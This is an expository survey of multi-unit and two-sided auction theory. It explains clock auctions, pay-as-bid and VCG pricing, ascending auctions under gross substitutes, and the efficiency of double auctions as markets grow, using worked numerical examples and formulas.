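A bidder who doesn't know the rivals' values can learn about them during an auction. *Optimal Strategy against Straightforward Bidding in Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) models France's 2020 sale of 5G frequencies. Bidders announce how many identical blocks they want at the current price. If the total exceeds the supply, the price rises and they bid again, but they may not increase their demand. After each round, everyone learns the total demand.

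The study assumes that the rivals use *straightforward bidding*, meaning that they ask for the quantity they would want if the auction ended at the current price. It calculates the best strategy against them. A bidder who knew the rivals' values would work out the price of each possible quantity. Suppose five blocks are for sale, and the bidder values a first, second and third block at 50, 45 and 40.

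| Price | Blocks the rivals want | Blocks left | Bidder's gain from taking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 40 |
| 20 | 3 | 2 | 55 |
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 45 |

The bidder does best by asking for two blocks, which ends the auction at 20. Straightforward bidding, which means asking for three, would push the price up to 30. Because the bidder asks for only two, the third block goes to a rival who values it at no more than 30. It is worth 40 to the bidder, so at least 10 of welfare is lost.

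When the bidder doesn't know the rivals' values, it has to weigh stopping now against the chance that rivals will soon want less. Zeroual and colleagues show that the bidder can base this decision on the latest round alone, rather than the entire history of the auction, if the rivals' next demand depends on their past demands only through the most recent one. They also prove that under the best strategy, the bidder never asks for more than it would under straightforward bidding.

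If the rivals also adopt this strategy, the bidder's expected gain doesn't fall, provided that high demand in one round makes high demand in the next more likely. Rivals who ask for less let the auction end sooner, at a lower price. The strategies aren't necessarily an equilibrium, because a bidder who knew that the rivals were asking for less might prefer a different strategy.

### Paying one's own bids

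In a *pay-as-bid auction*, winners pay what they bid for each unit, so lowering the bid for a later unit doesn't reduce the price of earlier ones. Ausubel and colleagues prove that this auction has an efficient equilibrium if bidders value all their units equally, have equal capacities and draw their values independently from the same distribution. In their example with values from 0 to 100, both bidders bid half their value for each unit. The bidder with the higher value wins both units, and expected revenue is 66.67, while the uniform-price auction may bring in zero.

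When bidders' values come from different ranges, a pay-as-bid auction can be less efficient than a uniform-price auction, and its revenue can be lower or higher. If one bidder's value lies between 0 and 80 and the other's between 40 and 80, pay-as-bid is inefficient and raises 61.99 on average, compared with 73.33 in the efficient equilibrium of the uniform-price auction. If the ranges are 0 to 66.67 and 0 to 133.33, pay-as-bid yields welfare of 141.68, compared with 144.44 under truthful bidding at a uniform price, but it raises more revenue, 61.19 against 55.56.

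When a second unit is worth less to bidders than a first, bidders in a pay-as-bid auction understate their value for the first unit more than for the second. One bidder's bid for a second unit may then beat a rival's bid for a first unit, even though the rival values the unit more. If second units are worth little, the uniform-price equilibrium that gives each bidder one unit is close to efficient and does better than pay-as-bid. If second units are worth almost as much as first units, pay-as-bid does better.

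Revenue comparisons also depend on how many bidders take part. In a linear model where bidders have identical values and the supply is uncertain, pay-as-bid pricing raises more revenue on average than uniform pricing if the number of bidders is fixed. But uniform pricing leaves bidders more profit and so can attract more of them, which may reverse the ranking. Risk-averse sellers prefer uniform pricing when there are enough bidders.

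Vickrey (1961) had proposed payments that remove any reason for buyers to ask for fewer units than they want, an early form of the VCG mechanism. In an auction of identical units, a winner pays the highest losing bids made by others, one for each unit won. Buyer B, who values each of two items at 2 and faces a rival with a single bid of 1.1, would pay a total of 1.1 for both. If B asked for only one item, it would save 1.1 but lose an item worth 2.

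Under these payments, two bidders may pay different prices for identical units. Markakis and Telelis suggest that uniform pricing is popular partly because people bidding on behalf of an employer never have to explain why a competitor paid less.

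## Ascending auctions for different goods, 1982 to 2006

VCG payments give buyers no reason to understate their demand, but calculating them takes a great deal of information. Twenty different items can form over a million bundles, and a sealed-bid VCG auction requires each buyer to report a value for every one. In an ascending auction, buyers only say what they want at the prices they see. Economists therefore looked for an ascending auction for different goods that would be as efficient and as hard to manipulate as VCG. Zhang (2026) argues in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that, for a single item, a rising price may also make it easier to recognize that truthful bidding is best, because bidders only have to decide whether to stay in for one more step.

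### Firms bidding for workers

Most of this work builds on a procedure from labour economics. Kelso and Crawford (1982), in *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes*, studied firms that compete for workers by raising salaries. A firm can hire several workers, but each worker takes only one job. In auction terms, the firms are buyers, the workers are items and the salaries are prices.

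1. Every price starts at zero, and each buyer bids on all the items in a favourite bundle.
2. If several buyers bid on an item, the auctioneer provisionally accepts the best bid and rejects the others.
3. A buyer whose bid the auctioneer rejected must offer one more unit of money to bid on that item again.
4. Buyers choose their favourite bundles at the new prices, but they may not withdraw a bid that the auctioneer has provisionally accepted.
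5. When a round brings no rejections, buyers receive the items they hold and pay their bids.

Step 4 works only because of gross substitutes. When a buyer loses an item, its price rises, while the prices of the items the buyer still holds stay the same. Under gross substitutes, the buyer still wants those items, so the ban on withdrawing bids never forces anyone to keep something unwanted. Every buyer therefore ends up with a favourite bundle. Any unsold item still has a price of zero, because once an item attracts a bid, it always has one. Apart from rounding to the smallest unit of money, the final prices clear the market.

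The same procedure fails in the shoe market, which has no clearing prices. The wearer values the pair at 3 and a single shoe at nothing, while the collector values either shoe at 2 and wants only one. The wearer bids on both shoes and the collector bids on whichever is cheaper, so they keep outbidding each other until both prices reach about 1.5 and the pair costs the wearer 3. If the collector then outbids the wearer on the left shoe, the wearer stops bidding but still has to pay 1.5 for a useless right shoe.

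If the wearer could withdraw the bid, the right shoe would remain unsold at a positive price. The auctioneer would have to lower the price, and as soon as it fell, both buyers would want the right shoe again.

Complements don't always cause this problem. If the collector valued a shoe at only 1.4, a price of 1.4 for each shoe would clear the market. But Gul and Stacchetti proved that for any buyer who violates gross substitutes, one can add some group of one-item buyers so that no prices clear the market. For the wearer, that group can be just the collector with the original value.

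Kelso and Crawford gave an example of a buyer who violates gross substitutes even though each additional item adds less value than it would have added to a smaller bundle. Gul and Stacchetti found an equivalent condition for gross substitutes that is easier to picture. If a buyer's bundle is not a favourite at the current prices, the buyer must be able to improve it by adding one item, dropping one, or swapping one for another. With shoes at 1 each, a wearer who has none fails this condition, because buying the pair would bring a gain of 1 but buying just one shoe would bring a loss of 1.

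### The lowest and highest clearing prices

In Gul and Stacchetti's own auction, buyers list all their favourite bundles at the current prices instead of placing bids. For each set of items, the auctioneer finds the smallest number of items from the set that each buyer could get in one of their favourite bundles. The set's excess demand is the sum of these numbers minus the number of items in the set. The auctioneer raises the prices of the items in the set with the largest excess demand, choosing the smallest such set if several tie.

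Buyer C from the earlier example values s at 8, t at 9 and both at 12, while buyer D values them at 6, 8 and 14. When each item costs 3, C would accept either t alone or both items, and D insists on both. The pair has an excess of one because C needs at least one item and D needs two. Item t alone also has an excess of one because both buyers need it, so only its price rises.

This auction ended at prices of 6 and 7, the lowest that clear the market. Let $W(M)$ be the highest welfare that the items in $M$ can produce. Gul and Stacchetti proved that under gross substitutes, the lowest and highest clearing prices of item $j$ are

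$$\underline{p}_j = W(M+j) - W(M), \qquad \overline{p}_j = W(M) - W(M-j),$$

where $M+j$ contains a second copy of $j$ and $M-j$ leaves $j$ out. The lowest price is therefore the welfare gain from one more copy of the item, and the highest is the loss from removing it.

| | Item s | Item t |
|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare with the original items | 16 | 16 |
| With one more copy of this item | 22 | 23 |
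| Without this item | 9 | 8 |
| Lowest clearing price | 6 | 7 |
| Highest clearing price | 7 | 8 |

An extra copy of s would go to D, who values s and t together at 6 more than t alone. At any price of s below 6, D would want s as well as t, so demand for s would exceed supply.

Not every combination of prices within these ranges clears the market. If both items cost 7, for instance, C prefers t to s. But the clearing prices form a *lattice*, which means that if two price lists clear the market, so do the list with the lower price for each item and the list with the higher price for each item. Prices of 6 and 8 clear this market, as do 6.5 and 7.5. Therefore 6 and 7.5 also clear it, as do 6.5 and 8.

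To see why, suppose price lists $p$ and $q$ both clear the market, but a buyer wants to change bundles when each item has the lower of its two prices. Under gross substitutes, the buyer must then gain by adding one item, dropping one, or swapping one for another. Suppose the buyer gains by swapping $a$ for $b$, where $a$ is cheaper under $p$ and $b$ is cheaper under $q$. Under $q$, $b$ costs the same as in the combined list and $a$ costs more, so the buyer would gain even more from the swap. This is impossible because $q$ clears the market. The other cases are similar.

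Because clearing prices form a lattice, one price list is the lowest for every item at once. All buyers prefer this list to any other clearing prices, and the ascending auction stops there. Malik (2025), in *Walrasian equilibrium*, uses Tarski's fixed-point theorem to give a new proof that clearing prices exist and form a lattice in markets where each buyer wants one item and each seller owns one.

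### Buyers who want one item each

Gabrielle Demange, David Gale and Marilda Sotomayor designed an ascending auction for one-item buyers in 1986. Suppose three buyers compete for two flats.

| | Value of the park flat | Value of the street flat |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer E | 10 | 7 |
| Buyer F | 9 | 4 |
| Buyer G | 6 | 5 |

When both prices are zero, all three buyers want the park flat. Its price rises to 3. At that price, E is equally happy with either flat and G already prefers the street flat. Three buyers now compete for two flats, so both prices rise together until G drops out, when the park flat is at 8 and the street flat is at 5. F gets the park flat and E gets the street flat, which gives the highest possible welfare, 16.

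These prices are also the VCG payments. Without F, E would get the park flat and G the street flat, for a total welfare of 15. With F, E gets the street flat and the others' total welfare is 7, so F's presence lowers it by 8. E's presence lowers the others' total welfare from 14 to 9, a difference of 5.

Herman Leonard had already proved that VCG payments equal the lowest clearing prices whenever buyers want one item each. The VCG payment for an item is what the other buyers would gain from having it as well as their own items, while its lowest clearing price is what all the buyers together would gain from a second copy. When a second copy is added, one buyer takes it and gives up their old item, another buyer takes that, and so on. If this chain reached the buyer who holds the original copy, that buyer would give it up, and the moves so far would only have reshuffled the original items.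 That cannot raise welfare, because the original division was already the best. The chain can therefore skip those moves and leave this buyer out without reducing the gain, so the two amounts are the same.

If buyers who each want one item report their values and pay the lowest clearing prices, reporting truthfully is therefore best for each of them, whatever the others do. In the ascending auction, truthful answers form an equilibrium. If buyers instead pay the highest clearing prices, which are 9 and 6 here, truthful reporting isn't always best, because F could get the park flat for 8.50 by reporting a value of 8.50.

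*Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2026) extended the case for the lowest Walrasian prices to buyers whose willingness to pay depends on how much they spend. If this dependence can take any form and there are more buyers than items, charging these prices is the only rule that is strategy-proof, sells every item, treats identical buyers equally, never pays buyers and never leaves them worse off than if they had not taken part.

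Reporting demand truthfully is also a best choice when all buyers have additive values. A buyer's interest in one item then doesn't depend on the other items, so the sale splits into a separate auction for each item. Each item's price stops at the second-highest value for that item, which is again the VCG payment.

### When buyers want several items

When some buyers are additive and others want only one item, truthful reporting may no longer be an equilibrium. For example, in the market of A and B, B pays 2.2 at the clearing prices but would pay 1.1 under VCG.

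D faces a similar gap. The lowest clearing price of t is 7, but D's VCG payment is 4, which is what t would add to C's bundle. A second copy of t would go to C. C would then give up s, and D would take it while keeping t. D's demand for a second item therefore helps set the price of the first. When D hid this demand earlier, the price of t fell to 4, the same as the VCG payment.

Gul and Stacchetti proved that a winner's VCG payment never exceeds the cost of the items won at clearing prices. Suppose a winner were replaced by a buyer who valued each of those items at exactly its price and wanted nothing else. The same prices and allocation would still clear the market, so the allocation would still be efficient. Giving the items to the other buyers could therefore raise their combined value by no more than the items' total price, and that increase is the VCG payment.

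The gap between payments at the clearing price and VCG payments can be large even when the goods are identical. In one of Gul and Stacchetti's examples, two buyers compete for three units, and each values a first unit at 10, a second at 8 and a third at 2. The only clearing price is 8. One buyer gets two units for 16 and the other gets one for 8, so each gains 2. Under VCG, they would pay 10 and 2 respectively. Either buyer could raise its gain from 2 to 8 by asking for a single unit, since the price would then stop at 2.

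If the lowest clearing prices equal the VCG payments, truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the ascending auction. A buyer who misreports could get a different bundle, but would pay at least as much for it as under VCG, where misreporting does not help. Gul and Stacchetti also proved that the gap between the lowest clearing prices and the VCG payments disappears in a large enough market. With $m$ different items, $m+1$ copies of every item and every buyer are enough. If there are several copies of D, another one can take the s that C gives up, so no single D affects the price of t. In the wheat market, by contrast, the gain from lying shrank as the number of traders grew but never reached zero.

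### Why rising prices reveal too little

Gul and Stacchetti proved that, with at least three buyers and four items, an auctioneer cannot in general run an ascending auction and then charge VCG payments instead of the final prices. The theorem allows any gross-substitutes valuations. It assumes that prices never fall and that the auctioneer learns only what buyers want at the prices reached during the auction.

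Their example has items a, b, c and d. Buyer 2 values a at 6 and c at some amount $x$ between 1 and 3, but needs only one of the two. Buyer 3 also needs only one of a and c, but values c at 6 and a at some amount $y$ between 1 and 3. Buyer 2 also values b at 6, and buyer 3 values d at 6. Buyer 1 wants one item from the pair a and b and one from the pair c and d. Buyer 1 values each of these at 8 and would pay only 1 more for the second item of either pair.

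The market clears only when every item is priced at 6. In one efficient division, buyer 1 gets a and c, buyer 2 gets b, and buyer 3 gets d. Without buyer 3, buyer 1 could switch from c to d and buyer 2 could take c, which would raise the other buyers' total value by $x$. Buyer 3's VCG payment is therefore $x$, and similarly buyer 2's is $y$.

To find out $x$, the auctioneer must see when buyer 2 becomes interested in c. That happens only if c costs at most $x$ and a costs at least $6-x$ more than c. Since $x$ is below 3, the price of a must pass 3 while the price of c is still below 3. To find out $y$, the auctioneer needs the price of c to pass 3 while the price of a is still below 3. If prices never fall, at most one of these two price paths can occur.

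Kazumura and colleagues note that when utility is value minus payment, VCG is the only efficient and strategy-proof mechanism that never pays buyers and never leaves them worse off. An auction with a single path of rising prices therefore cannot have all these properties for every combination of buyers with gross-substitutes preferences.

### Winning units at different prices

In 2004, Lawrence Ausubel published an ascending auction for identical units that does produce VCG payments. Bidders announce how many units they want as the price rises. As soon as a bidder's rivals together want fewer units than are for sale, the bidder wins the difference at the current price.

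Suppose five units are for sale and a bidder always wants three. The rivals want five units until the price reaches 65, then four. This leaves one unit, which the bidder wins for 65. The rivals' demand falls to three at 75 and two at 85, so the bidder wins another unit at each of these prices and pays 225 in total.

At a uniform price of 85, the three units would have cost 255. The bidder could have ended a uniform-price auction at 75 by asking for only two units, which would have cost 150, so the third unit would have added 105 to the payment. In Ausubel's auction it adds only 85, the price at which a rival gave it up. The bidder therefore has no reason to refuse a third unit worth, say, 95.

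With different goods, a rise in the price of one can increase rivals' demand for another, so a bidder may lose units it had seemed certain to win. The auction in Ausubel's *An Efficient Dynamic Auction for Heterogeneous Commodities* (2006) takes such units back at the current price. In his example, three bidders compete for ten units of good A and eight of good B. For bidder 1, the auction runs as follows.

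| Prices of A and B | Units of A and B the rivals want | Change for bidder 1 | Total owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 10 and 8 | None | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 and 7 | Wins one A and one B | 9 |
| 5 and 7 | 8 and 5 | Wins one A and two B | 28 |
| 6 and 7 | 7 and 6 | Wins one A, loses one B | 27 |
| 7 and 8 | 6 and 6 | Wins one A | 34 |

Bidder 1 gets four units of A and two of B for 34, which would have cost 44 at the final prices. The three bidders together pay 106 instead of 134.

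A bidder might try to steer prices along a cheaper route, but Ausubel proved that this doesn't work against truthful rivals. Bidders pay for each unit what it was worth to the rival who gave it up. If the rivals' demand $x_j^0$ at the start exactly matches the supply, bidder $i$ pays

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \big( v_j(x_j^0) - v_j(x_j^*) \big),$$

where $x_j^*$ is what rival $j$ gets at the end. Only the first and last prices affect this sum. The bidder's utility is total welfare minus a fixed amount, so the bidder does best by helping the auction reach the efficient outcome, which truthful answers do.

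In 1959, Kenneth Arrow objected that market theory doesn't explain who changes prices if everybody takes them as given. In Ausubel's auction, bidders know that they can affect prices but still do best by acting as price-takers.

One difficulty is that, to produce VCG payments, the auction has to start at prices where the demand of a bidder's rivals matches the supply. In the example, the starting prices met this condition for all three bidders because each wanted the same amounts at first. Usually the right starting prices differ between bidders, so the auctioneer may have to run a separate price path for each.

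If prices follow a single path starting from zero, truthful bidding is still an equilibrium under gross substitutes, but only if bidders have to take part. Suppose three bidders value a single item at 10, 8 and 6. The winner would owe 14, and the losers would owe 6 and 8 despite getting nothing. These are not VCG payments, so Ausubel's results are consistent with the impossibility theorem, which covers only exact VCG payments and a single path of rising prices. Ausubel considers the restriction to a single rising path unwarranted, since prices in Walras's own process can fall as well as rise.

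He also describes an alternative he developed with Paul Milgrom in 2002, in which bidders name prices for whole packages. Under gross substitutes, truthful bidding is an equilibrium and again leads to the VCG outcome.

### Deficits when the participants own the goods

VCG payments may add up to a loss when participants trade with one another instead of buying from a seller. *When Walras meets Vickrey* (Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti, 2022) gives an example in which Leon owns a rare book worth 5 to him and William owns a stamp collection worth 2 to him. Leon values the stamps at 7, William values the book at 3, and neither gains from having a second object. A swap raises welfare from 7 to 10.

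Leon's participation lets William exchange an object worth 2 to him for one worth 3, so the mechanism pays Leon 1. William's participation lets Leon exchange an object worth 5 to him for one worth 7, so the mechanism pays William 2. Somebody else has to fund these payments, which total 3, the same as the total gain from the swap.

The book costs 1 more than the stamps at the clearing prices that suit Leon best, and the stamps cost 2 more than the book at the clearing prices that suit William best. Delacrétaz and colleagues proved that if traders own and want at most one object each, the VCG mechanism gives each of them the best terms available at any clearing prices.

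If all the objects are identical, buyers pay the lowest market-clearing price and sellers receive the highest. Suppose three buyers value a unit at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers value theirs at 3, 5 and 9. Two units are sold, and any price from 6 to 8 clears the market. The two successful buyers pay 6 each and the two successful sellers receive 8 each, which leaves a deficit of 4.

Traders who deal in several objects may get even better terms under VCG than at any clearing prices, so the deficit may be larger. Delacrétaz and colleagues conclude that when clearing prices exist, no efficient and strategy-proof mechanism can make a profit without leaving some trader worse off than before. If each trader deals in only one object, the VCG deficit is zero only when every trader would get the same terms at all clearing prices.

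## Two-sided auctions with private values, 1983 to 2006

A market with no outside money can avoid such deficits by having every buyer pay, and every seller receive, the same clearing price. In a *double auction*, buyers and sellers both submit offers and trade at this single price, as in the London gold auction and at stock-exchange openings. From 1983, economists worked out how much misreporting reduces trade in these auctions when traders know only their own values.

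In the standard model, $m$ buyers each want one unit and $m$ sellers each own one. A seller's *cost* is what the unit is worth to them if they keep it. Everybody submits one offer, and the auctioneer sorts all $2m$ offers from the lowest, $s_{(1)}$, to the highest, $s_{(2m)}$. Any price between the two middle offers clears the market. Exactly $m$ offers lie above such a price, so if $j$ of them come from buyers, $m-j$ come from sellers, and the remaining $j$ sellers are willing to sell. The *k-double auction* sets the price at

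$$p = (1-k)\,s_{(m)} + k\,s_{(m+1)}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1.$$

In the earlier market with buyers at 10, 8 and 6 and sellers at 3, 5 and 9, the middle offers are 6 and 8. With $k = 1/2$ the price is 7. With $k = 1$ it is 8, and the buyer who bid 8 could have lowered it to almost 6 by bidding just above 6. With $k = 0$ the price is 6, and the seller who asked for 5 could have raised the price to almost 8.

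### One buyer and one seller

A pair of traders has the most room to misreport, because neither faces any competition. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of rules can fully solve this problem. Suppose that the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent, and that each can fall anywhere in some interval. If the two intervals overlap, no mechanism has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with all of these properties:

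- the traders exchange the unit whenever the buyer values it more, and only then;
- neither trader expects to lose by taking part, whatever their own value;
- nobody outside the market contributes money.

Hurwicz's theorem required truthful reporting to be each trader's best choice whatever the others did. Here it only has to be best on average, and traders can pay each other in money, but the goals still conflict.

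Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a short proof based on VCG payments. Under VCG, the buyer pays the seller's cost and the seller receives the buyer's value. Each therefore gains the full difference between value and cost, and an outsider has to fund one of these gains. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both uniform between 0 and 1, this subsidy averages 1/6.

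The outsider cannot recover the money through participation fees, because a buyer with a value of 0 or a seller with a cost of 1 expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay. Other efficient mechanisms need at least as large a subsidy. A trader's chance of trading at each value determines how their expected gain changes from one value to the next, so any efficient mechanism gives traders the same expected gains as VCG, apart from a fixed fee or bonus. The smallest possible subsidy is therefore 1/6, which is also the average gain from trading efficiently.

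The theorem applies only when it is uncertain whether trade is worthwhile. If everyone knows that the seller's cost is below 0.4 and the buyer's value is above 0.6, they can always trade at 0.5. The theorem also requires values that vary continuously. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, so trading at a price of 2 whenever both agree is efficient. Ausubel and colleagues note that efficient trade may also be possible if the two values are correlated.

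### Trading only when the gain exceeds one quarter

Chatterjee and Samuelson's *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983) analyzed a game in which a buyer and a seller submit sealed offers. If they trade at the midpoint of their offers, the game is the k-double auction with $m = 1$ and $k = 1/2$. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which a seller with cost $c$ asks for $\tfrac23 c + \tfrac14$ and a buyer with value $v$ bids $\tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}$.

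To check the buyer's side, note that the seller's ask is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. If the buyer raises a bid of $b$ slightly, it may pass the seller's ask and win a unit, for a gain of $v - b$. But if the bid was already high enough, the buyer pays half the increase for nothing. The chance of this is proportional to $b - \tfrac14$, so the two effects balance when

$$v - b = \tfrac12\big(b - \tfrac14\big), \qquad\text{or}\qquad b = \tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}.$$

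A buyer with a value of 0.9 bids 0.68, and a seller with a cost of 0.3 asks for 0.45, so they trade at about 0.57. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48, and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for 0.52, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. In general, the two trade only if the buyer's value $v$ exceeds the seller's cost $c$ by at least 1/4.

The traders miss 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones. The difference $d = v - c$ has density $1 - d$ for positive $d$, so the expected gain is

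$$\int_{1/4}^{1} d(1-d)\,\mathrm{d}d = \frac{9}{64},$$

compared with 1/6 if they traded whenever $v$ exceeded $c$. They keep 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other mechanism with voluntary participation and no subsidy does better here. Under any mechanism that meets these conditions, the average gain per completed trade must be at least 1/2. If the traders exchanged the unit whenever the buyer valued it more than the seller, the average would be only 1/3. Excluding trades with a gain below 1/4 raises the average to exactly 1/2.

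The rules also require the traders to walk away in some cases where their offers have revealed their values and they know both could gain from trading. This happens with probability 7/32, when the total gain would be positive but below 1/4. If the traders expected to reopen negotiations in such cases, they would make different initial offers.

The same game has many other equilibria. In one, the buyer bids either 1/2 or 0 and the seller asks for either 1/2 or 1, so they trade only at a price of 1/2 and achieve 75 percent of the possible gains from trade. In another, the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks for 1, and they never trade. In theory, traders need not choose the linear equilibrium, but subjects' behavior in the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* was broadly consistent with it.

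### Why shading falls as the market grows

Bidding below one's value, or *shading*, is less attractive when a buyer competes with other buyers. Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, studied markets with $k = 1$, which makes the analysis easier. A seller then trades only at a price above their own ask, so the ask never sets the price they receive. Sellers therefore do best to report their true values whatever others do, and only buyers shade.

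Consider one buyer with value $v$, and suppose for now that everybody else is truthful and that all values come from a distribution $F$ with density $f$. To win a unit, the buyer must beat the $m$-th lowest of the other $2m-1$ offers. Let $g(b)$ be the probability density of that offer at $b$, and $M(b)$ the probability that a bid of $b$ sets the price. The best bid satisfies

$$(v-b)\,g(b) = M(b).$$

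The left side is the expected gain from passing another offer, and the right side is the expected cost of raising the price on a unit the buyer would have won anyway.

A bid sets the price only if exactly $m$ of the other $2m-1$ offers lie below it. For a bid of 0.5 and uniform values, this is as likely as getting exactly $m$ heads in $2m-1$ coin tosses. This probability falls as $m$ grows.

| Buyers, and sellers ($m$) | Chance that a bid of 0.5 sets the price | Chance that bidding 0.51 instead wins an extra unit | Value of a buyer whose best bid is 0.5 |
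|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 17.6% | 3.5% | 0.55 |
| 100 | 5.6% | 11% | 0.505 |

The chance of setting the price falls only with the square root of $m$. But the offer to beat also becomes more predictable, so for bids near the likely price, the chance that a small increase wins a unit rises with the square root of $m$. Together these effects make shading fall in proportion to $1/m$:

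$$v - b = \frac{F(b)}{m f(b)}.$$

For uniform values this gives $b = \frac{m}{m+1}v$, which is also the best reply when the other buyers use the same formula, so it describes an equilibrium. Buyers bid two thirds of their value when there are two traders on each side, and ten elevenths when there are ten.

With other distributions, the buyers' equilibrium strategies can be much more complicated. Satterthwaite and Williams avoided this difficulty by considering only the sellers' offers that a higher bid might pass, which alone give a buyer enough reason to raise a bid that is too low. They proved that in every equilibrium where all buyers use the same strategy and sellers are truthful, a buyer with value $v$ shades by at most $\kappa(v)/m$, where $\kappa(v)$ depends on the distributions of values but not on $m$. The bound can be loose. When values are uniform, it allows a buyer with value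 0.5 to shade by $1.5/m$, but in the equilibrium above that buyer shades by $0.5/(m+1)$.

When there are at least two traders on each side, the theorem also rules out strategies like bidding either 1/2 or 0. If several buyers submitted the same bid and there were too few units for all of them, any one of them could avoid the lottery by bidding slightly more.

When $k$ is strictly between 0 and 1, buyers and sellers can both influence the price they trade at, so both misreport. Satterthwaite and Williams expected the same rate to hold in this case but could not prove it. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) proved that misreports are at most a constant times $1/m$, and that the share of the possible gains lost is at most a constant times $1/m^2$.

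### Why the loss is quadratic

Satterthwaite and Williams calculated the loss for $k = 1$ and uniform values. They compared it with the loss under the mechanism that would maximize expected gains given the distributions of values, and with the loss when the price is fixed at 0.5 in advance.

| Buyers, and sellers ($m$) | Possible gains | Gains lost in the double auction | Share lost | Share lost in the best mechanism | Share lost at a fixed price |
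|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.0296 | 7.4% | 5.6% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 0.889 | 0.0155 | 1.7% | 1.5% | 18.3% |
| 8 | 1.882 | 0.0078 | 0.42% | 0.39% | 14.6% |
| 12 | 2.880 | 0.0052 | 0.18% | 0.17% | 12.6% |

A market of 24 traders loses less in total than a market of four, even though it has seven times as much to lose.

An approximate calculation for large $m$ explains the pattern. If everyone were truthful, the price would be about 1/2. Buyers with values near 1/2 shade their bids by about $1/(2m)$, which lowers the price to about $1/2 - 1/(4m)$. Sellers with costs between the new price and 1/2 no longer sell. With the $m$ sellers' costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, there are on average 0.25 such sellers, however large the market is. Buyers with values between 1/2 and about $1/2 + 1/(4m)$ no longer buy, and there are also 0.25 of them on average.

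The market therefore loses one trade in every four auctions or so. A lost trade would have brought a gain between 0 and $1/(2m)$, or $1/(4m)$ on average. The expected loss is a quarter of that, $1/(16m)$. The possible gains are about $m/4$, so the share lost is

$$\frac{1/(16m)}{m/4} = \frac{1}{4m^2}.$$

For $m = 12$ this gives 0.17 percent, close to the exact figure of 0.18 percent.

The same reasoning applies to other distributions. A misreport of order $1/m$ can block only trades whose gain is of order $1/m$, and few traders have values that close to the price. Halving the misreports therefore halves both the share of trades lost and the average gain lost on each. The loss in the linear model of demand schedules was quadratic for the same reason.

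### Comparing the double auction with other rules

With a fixed price, no trader has a reason to lie, but the mechanism loses far more of the possible gains from trade. At a price of 0.5, each trader is willing to trade with probability one half, so the numbers of willing buyers and sellers typically differ by on the order of $\sqrt{m}$. The mechanism must then turn away some traders at random, including some with a lot to gain. Rustichini's 1992 discussion paper, an earlier version of the 1994 article, gives a loss of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ for this mechanism and of order $1/m$ for a mechanism with separate prices for buyers and sellers.

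Satterthwaite and Williams (2002), in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, showed that no mechanism in a broad class has a worst-case loss that shrinks faster than the k-double auction's as the market grows. The class contains all mechanisms in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium, no trader expects to lose by taking part, and payments balance on average. By the revelation principle, the result also covers the equilibria of mechanisms in which traders misreport. The worst-case loss at each market size is the largest share of the gains from trade that a mechanism loses over a range of distributions of buyers' values and sellers' costs.

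A rate is a poor guide to small markets, and another mechanism might still do better for particular distributions. Satterthwaite and Williams therefore compared the double auction with the best mechanism for each of various distributions, with two, four and eight traders on each side. The double auction's loss was at most marginally larger. The best mechanism is also less practical because its rules depend on the distributions, which whoever runs it must know, whereas the double auction uses the same rule in every market.

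This worst case is milder than the one used in the price of anarchy for auctions with known values. The comparison averages over the values that traders might draw, so rare, unlucky combinations have little weight. It also covers only traders who want or own a single unit, which excludes the large buyers who profit most from demand reduction.

### Few buyers, several units and shared information

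As in the wheat market, adding traders to only one side may not reduce misreporting. Suppose a single buyer faces $n$ sellers, with $k = 1$ and uniform values. Raising the bid helps the buyer only if it passes the lowest ask, whose density at $b$ is $n(1-b)^{n-1}$. It raises the price the buyer pays only if the bid sets the price, which happens with probability $nb(1-b)^{n-1}$. The best bid therefore satisfies $v - b = b$, so the buyer bids half their value. When $n$ is large, this shading loses little of the gains from trade, because the cheapest seller usually asks for less than the bid anyway, but adding sellers doesn't reduce the shading. Accordingly, when Williams extended the 1989 bound to unequal numbers of buyers and sellers, $m$ became the smaller of the two numbers.

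The 1989 and 1994 theorems assume that values are independent and that each trader owns or wants only one unit. The 1989 paper and the 1992 version of the 1994 article also assume that traders on the same side follow the same strategy. Cripps and Swinkels (2006), in *Efficiency of large double auctions*, removed most of these restrictions. Their traders may own or want several units, differ systematically, and turn up at random. Values may be correlated if they satisfy a weak condition that Cripps and Swinkels call "a little independence".

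They proved that the inefficiency of every nontrivial equilibrium vanishes at the rate $1/n^{2-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha > 0$, where $n$ measures the size of the market, which is almost as fast as the quadratic rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, a tenfold increase in $n$ divides a loss that follows this rate by about 79 instead of 100. Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018), in *Price Discovery*, point out that the result concerns large numbers of traders and comes without worked examples, so it offers little guidance on a market with four or eight participants.

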